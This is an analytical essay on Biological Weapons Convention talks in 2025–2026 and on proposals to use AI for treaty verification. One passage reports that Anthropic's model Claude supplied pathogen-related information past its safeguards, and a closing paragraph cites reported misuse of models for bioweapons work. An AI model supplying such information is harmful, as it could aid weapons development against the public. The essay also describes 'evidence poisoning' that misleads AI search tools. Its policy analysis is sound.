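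But a testbed would help only where members lack knowledge. Canada's studies went to governments that were already writing a treaty with inspections and an organisation to run them, whereas BWC members have not agreed that they want an organisation. Zanders argued that they had, because a General Assembly committee adopted a Kazakh-led resolution on the subject without a vote in November 2024. He read too much into the resolution, which only encouraged the Working Group to consider "the possibility" of an agency. The European Union said at the time that endorsing any single solution was premature. The October draft is no firmer, since it asks members to "continue to explore" options. By the standard Zanders applied to the science mechanism in 2021, this is some way short of external consensus. Governments might also distrust technical reports from the one state promoting a particular agency,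 so a research institute or a group of countries might make a better publisher.

### The negotiations after the draft

Zanders' optimism about December 2025 proved wrong. When the Working Group's seventh session closed on 12 December, delegates had just reached page 21 of a 29-page revised draft and had agreed about half of the text, according to CBW Events. They adopted only a procedural report. The annual meeting of all members, which came next, stopped when Russia blocked its agenda. Delegates used some of the empty days to continue negotiating the Working Group's text. To keep up momentum, they also scheduled a five-day session for February 2026, using days from the two weeks planned for August.

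In February delegates agreed on the size and funding of the Reporting Committee, but other parts of the design became harder as they looked at them closely. Some wanted the mechanism to continue until a review conference ended it, and others wanted each conference to renew it. They could not agree whether a government or the mechanism's chair should replace an expert who left. Under a plan that was gaining support, the chair would compile the list of committee members before the review conference, but the mechanism would have no chair until that conference created it. Guthrie thought the mechanism would need a one-off arrangement to start.

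By the end of that week delegates had provisionally agreed about 75 per cent of the report. At the next session, from 17 to 21 August, they raised this to 93.5 per cent, including passages settled only in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Meyer opened the session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and govern them.

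Delegates made considerable progress on the science mechanism that week. They agreed that the Review Group would report to members every year and that each review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. They also settled the paragraphs on the Review Group's topics, on temporary working groups and on the composition of the Reporting Committee, with members meeting informally to fill a vacancy. They did not decide what should happen to an expert who concealed a conflict of interest. A United Nations transcript of the session shows that the text still included the clause requiring a review conference to renew the mandate.

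On the first day, Meyer had set aside the two most difficult questions: the role of consensus in the new bodies, and how much authority to give the annual meeting, which Iran has long wanted to keep from taking substantive decisions. The science mechanism depends heavily on the second question, because if only a review conference can choose its themes and appoint its committee, a deadlocked conference could leave it idle for five years. Some delegates wanted the next annual meeting to step in if that happened, as the 2017 meeting did after the 2016 review conference failed.

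The 93.5 per cent figure therefore overstates how close the members were to agreement. They had accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the whole report, and if they did not, no government would be bound by what it had agreed. In Zanders' terms, they had worked out most of the internal consensus, but the external consensus still depended on the last few paragraphs. The opposition was also wider than the single state he had suspected in 2021. Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and noted that their ministers had promised closer cooperation on the BWC a week before the August session. His daily reports also show that the United States alone opposed letting the cooperation fund take money from outside the membership, and that at one point it alone refused compromise wording on the geographical and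 gender balance of the science experts.

Zanders co-wrote a briefing note for the August session under the heading *Vision 2030 and Beyond*, with which Pugwash returned to a chemical or biological weapons treaty meeting for the first time in ten years. According to Pugwash, the note presents its three pillars (institutions, verification and science review) as parts of a single requirement to keep the ban relevant over the coming decades. The Working Group had been negotiating the same three subjects in separate annexes and clusters, at very different speeds.

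The group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie doubted that members would pay for another four years of talks if these failed, and he had heard individual delegates ask whether a different forum might work better. He suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925, whose members could seek scientific advice to help investigate alleged attacks. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so its members would not have to create a matching body for cooperation.

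## AI as a tool for verifying the Convention

The members of the Convention have made one sustained attempt to design verification for it. A group of government experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 possible measures, but thought none would be enough alone. The Ad Hoc Group continued this work until 2001, when the United States announced that it saw no value in further talks. In his Brussels talk of November 2024, published on The Trench, Zanders said that much of the thinking about verification had not moved beyond that period, and that people had since proposed many schemes but seldom discussed the basic concept. He asked the members to first settle why to verify, what to verify, how to do it, and who should do it, and he mentioned AI only in connection with how to do it.

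### The four questions

Nearly all BWC members accept that the treaty should be verifiable, but they disagree about the purpose. Some may want to demonstrate their compliance, and others to deter or detect violations and trigger a response. The chemical weapons negotiators started with more agreement. None disputed that someone had to check the destruction of stockpiles, or that private companies in some countries had helped make the weapons. The BWC also required members to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use within nine months of its entry into force. But its drafters didn't assign anyone to check, so they never had to explain what checking was for. Zanders thinks the main task now is to prevent future armament. He also wants developing countries to state what they expect from verification, because the Cold War debate mostly reflected the security demands of East and West.

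The second question is harder than it looks. The ban in Article I and the duty to destroy weapons in Article II do not change, but Articles III and IV, on transfers and national implementation, depend on each government's own laws. Some members would also want to verify cooperation under Article X. Article I does not mention research, so members would have to decide whether verification should cover it. They also lack a clear idea of what a biological weapons programme would look like today, since the old American, British and Soviet programmes may be poor guides. Finally, they would have to choose a standard of verification. In Zanders' terms, "adequate" verification tolerates some uncertainty where a violation is unlikely to pose a serious threat, "effective" verification gives enough warning to act, and "certain" verification gives complete assurance.

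Zanders turns to the tools only after this. The familiar ones include declarations, inspections and remote sensing. The newer ones include AI, which could analyse data or detect anomalies in certain routine operations. He also lists common laboratory standards, open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information), and methods for dealing with disinformation and other hybrid threats. The members could then decide who would use these tools, perhaps a dedicated organisation working with governments, civil society and the agencies that certify standards.

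This order makes particular sense for AI. An anomaly is a departure from normal activity, so designers of a detector need to know which activity they are monitoring and what a violation might look like. The standard of verification also determines how many mistakes they can allow. Members who would settle for "adequate" verification might accept a statistical tool that those who insist on certainty would reject.

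### Trump's proposal and the side event

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had opposed verification mechanisms for more than two decades. In his January 2026 analysis on The Trench, Zanders noted that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. Trump blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on reckless experiments overseas and said that many countries were continuing dangerous research. He did not explain what the system would verify or how it would use AI.

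Zanders was sceptical but waited for the December meetings in Geneva before commenting. He expected a real initiative to produce a concept note, a working paper or at least a statement by an official, but none appeared. He also studied Trump's tone and posture to separate the prepared text from the improvised remarks, and repeated a Geneva rumour that Health Secretary Robert Kennedy Jr. had pressed for the passage late in the drafting. Trump's delivery and the rumour are weak grounds for judging a government's intentions, but the missing documents are better evidence that officials had not worked out a plan.

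The United States held a lunchtime side event on 15 December, the only day the annual meeting of members sat before Russia's objection to the agenda ended it. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions for discussion, the first being "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, gave the main speech, and officials from the Departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy spoke after him.

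In 29 years of BWC meetings, Zanders could recall only three earlier visits by a US Secretary or Under Secretary of State: John Bolton in 2001, Ellen Tauscher in 2009 and Hillary Clinton in 2011. All three had addressed the official meeting, and he asked why DiNanno had not. Russia's objection does not explain this, because the US mission had announced the side event more than a week earlier. Still, such a rare visit suggests that Washington attached some importance to the subject.

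### What DiNanno proposed

DiNanno said that AI could strengthen implementation, enhance compliance and "possibly support eventual verification measures". Zanders objected that the uses the American speakers described were tenuously connected to national implementation and preparedness, and did not amount to verification. His objection depends on what counts as verification. If it means that someone other than the state itself checks its compliance with the treaty, most of DiNanno's list does not qualify, though parts of it come close.

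Zanders began with confidence-building measures, the annual reports that members submit on relevant facilities and activities. AI could help officials collect the information and fill in the forms. That would improve the reports without checking their accuracy. But he counts declarations and their analysis among the standard instruments of verification. Software that compared a country's reports with its scientific publications or trade records would do part of an inspector's job.

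DiNanno's second use, flagging potentially problematic research, is similar to the anomaly detection Zanders mentioned a year earlier. It assumes that members want to verify research, but they have not decided whether they do.

DiNanno's next category was support for national capabilities, which included monitoring supply chains, detecting a biological attack early, and improving investigations, including finding out who was responsible. Governments monitor supply chains to enforce their own controls, and early detection is part of preparedness. But Zanders's objection is too sweeping when applied to investigation, because he himself had included alleged use among the things that members might verify. It still has some force, because a government that investigates with its own tools produces an accusation that other members have no obligation to accept.

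The last item was better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that companies do not supply dangerous sequences to criminals or terrorists. This is useful for national implementation of the Convention, but it would do little against a state programme, because a government could make its own DNA or exempt its own orders from screening.

Zanders was therefore mostly right. Some of these tools could become part of a verification system if the members decided who would use them and on whom, but DiNanno proposed no such arrangement. He turned to verification in his final paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" but did not mention AI.

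The other speakers hardly discussed verification and instead described using AI for threat modelling, pandemic monitoring, and developing drugs and vaccines. The Energy Department's scientific adviser did raise a relevant difficulty: new AI tools will keep replacing old ones, and someone has to maintain their reliability and the quality of their data. A representative of a non-governmental organisation then asked how to prepare AI for verification, how to ensure that it works, and how to keep confidence in AI-assisted verification from eroding. According to Zanders, the speakers sidestepped all three questions.

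Trump had promised a system that "everyone can trust", so these questions were central to his proposal. A state that came under suspicion because of a model's output would want to know who had trained the model, on what data, and how often it was wrong. If the developers were American, Iran and Russia would be unlikely to trust their answers.

### The case for using the opening

Eleven days before the side event, Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) that specialists were paying too much attention to the technical idea. He agreed that AI would not solve verification, and noted that some experts think true verification may be impossible because the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon. He was more interested in the political signal.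 The United States, which had rejected the 2001 protocol, was now calling for enforcement, and Russia, which often obstructs BWC talks, had called the proposal "brilliant".

Fluegel wanted diplomats to welcome the speech at the December session and work out the substance later. They could then direct American interest towards what many members already wanted. The United States could supply poorer countries with AI tools for biomedical research, which would count as cooperation under Article X, and for preparing confidence-building reports. In return, the administration would gain a prominent channel for exporting American technology.

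He treated the proposal's vagueness as an advantage, as it had been when France first suggested a science board for the OPCW. But France was in talks that were already producing a treaty, whereas the United States gave the other delegations no text to work on. Fluegel himself warned that the administration might abandon the commitment, and thought the lack of action since the speech was already a sign of this.

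Zanders cited three other responses, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), James Revill and Glenn Cross. He grouped them with Fluegel's as cautious endorsements that outlined how AI might support verification or help with confidence-building reports. NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed Trump's attention to the subject and said it was pursuing a pilot project to test methods. It had already recommended using AI to look for signs of high-risk or illicit work. But it wanted technology to be part of a broader strategy that included better confidence-building measures, international assessments of national compliance, a stronger Implementation Support Unit and a formal mechanism for science review.

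Before Trump's speech, Revill (2024), who heads UNIDIR's work on weapons of mass destruction, had described a gap between what was technically possible in verification and what the members would accept. His *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* reports that participants in the Working Group's discussions in December 2023 recognised that open-source methods and microbial forensics, which can help trace where a microbe came from, offered possibilities that negotiators had lacked in the 1990s. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly concludes of the American plan that AI cannot create a verification regime the members have not agreed to, but could help them collect and compare information under the existing treaty. Zanders would probably accept most of this. He differs from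 Fluegel mainly over how much effort other governments should put into an offer with so little in it.

The United States took positions on verification in 2026, but they had no apparent connection with AI. In February there was a clear consensus in the Working Group that the next review conference should create an open-ended group on compliance and verification. The United States proposed that this group focus on Articles I and II, according to CBW Events. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, and others pointed out that further articles also contain prohibitions. At the August session the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the text on verification, CBW Events reported. The only working paper submitted by the start of that session came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities.

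The US government had thus begun to answer the second of Zanders' questions, but it does not appear to have published a description of the system Trump promised. Its interest in AI and biology continued at home. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving biosecurity work, years after cutting the departments responsible for it, because of fears that AI could enable biological attacks.

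### Anomalies in ordinary biotechnology

Ten days after Trump's speech, more than 75 people joined the first online meeting of the revived Pugwash working group on chemical and biological weapons. Several were concerned that his statement lacked substance. Participants also asked how AI could effectively detect anomalies, given the nature of the biotechnology industry and life sciences research. Pugwash did not record an answer, and the side event later left the question unanswered too.

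Legitimate laboratories often do unusual things, so even a fairly accurate detector could raise many false alarms if it monitored enough of them. If it monitored 10,000 innocent laboratories and wrongly flagged one per cent, inspectors would have 100 false alarms to investigate, each a possible diplomatic dispute, and would have to find any real violator among them.

Unusual work also reveals little about intent. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* describes how the AI company Anthropic tried to assess the intentions of people using its models for biology. The company combined technical signs, such as whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic, with the user's country, institution and attempts to hide their identity. Its safeguards still did not stop all activity that could contribute to a weapon. In one case, its model Claude supplied information because the research had peaceful uses and explicitly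 focused on weakening a pathogen. A treaty body that relied on published papers and official declarations would usually have less information than Anthropic, which could see what its users were asking.

The prospects are better where normal activity is well defined. At a UNIDIR event in August 2026, speakers described VERIBIO, an early-stage project at two universities in Hamburg. Its researchers are developing ways to monitor industrial bioprocesses without exposing confidential company details. According to UNIDIR, they use an AI model to detect when a bacterial strain's "fingerprint" differs from what they expect, which could mean that someone has substituted a strain that produces a harmful agent. This would be verification by Zanders' standards, and it fits his brief description of AI detecting anomalies in routine operations. But it would presumably require measurements inside the plant,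 and so the host state's consent. It would not find a secret facility and would be much less useful in a research laboratory where the work changes every month.

VERTIC and King's College London adapted a method from nuclear safeguards. They started with hypothetical weapons scenarios, mapped the steps from acquiring an agent to turning it into a weapon, and listed what an outsider might observe along the way. Then they assessed which monitoring measures would detect those signs, and found gaps in what the existing confidence-building measures would capture. The exercise bears on Zanders' complaint that nobody knows what a modern programme would look like, and suggests that researchers can work on "what" and "how" together while governments are still arguing about "why".

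The Pugwash participants' caution about scientific hype also applies to AI. They wanted analysts to re-examine the Cold War assumption, among others, that states would use these weapons in large-scale wars. They thought an attacker today might target an economy or a health system instead. A detector designed to find military-scale production could easily miss the small quantities needed for sabotage or assassination. The participants also recommended testing proposed measures under realistic conditions, in voluntary exercises by one country or a small group. Countries could test an AI system this way well before the Convention's members agreed to adopt it.

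### AI and open-source evidence

Both NTI and Fluegel expect AI to help find hints of covert weapons work, and Fluegel suggests scanning public information. *Evidence Poisoning* (2026), an essay by the Dutch specialist Nico Dekens, is about the weaknesses of such evidence. Dekens published it on his blog in May, and The Trench reprinted it in July. The site's introduction connects the essay with chemical and biological weapons by noting that information warfare has accompanied recent chemical attacks, poisonings and accusations of illicit biological research. It adds that propagandists sometimes plant material years in advance to make a later claim plausible.

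Dekens defines evidence poisoning as the contamination of public information with fake, misleading or artificially amplified material that investigators may later take for evidence. The material can be synthetic, such as a forged document or an invented expert, or genuine but given a false date or place. He does not discuss biology or treaties. In a typical case, an anonymous account makes a claim, other accounts repeat it, and a low-quality website turns it into an article. An AI search tool then summarises the results as the view of "several online sources", although they all go back to the same post.

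Zanders recommends tracing a claim to its earliest appearance, finding out who controls the source, checking whether the sources are independent of one another, and stating a level of confidence instead of calling the claim "verified". He accepts AI for translation, for extracting names and for building timelines from checked material. But he insists that an AI answer is only a lead, and that an analyst must reconstruct the chain of sources by hand.

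A system that searched the internet for signs of a biological weapons programme would give governments a reason to plant false ones. Russia has spent years spreading claims about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. A model that counted repetition as confirmation could treat that campaign as strong evidence, and other BWC members would have good reason to distrust the system. Human analysts can make the same mistake, but an automated search could repeat it on a much larger scale.

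Zanders has written very little about AI as a source of new biological risk. The 2026 archive of The Trench contains two posts, his analysis of the American proposal and the Dekens reprint, and neither examines whether AI makes biological weapons easier to develop. The evidence has grown. In September 2026 Anthropic documented, for the first time, misuse of its models that could support bioweapons development, and Google reported a user who had tried to create a weapons guide, according to NTI. Zanders' work on the general purpose criterion implies that a weapon designed with AI is as illegal as any other, but he has not assessed how much AI would help someone make one.
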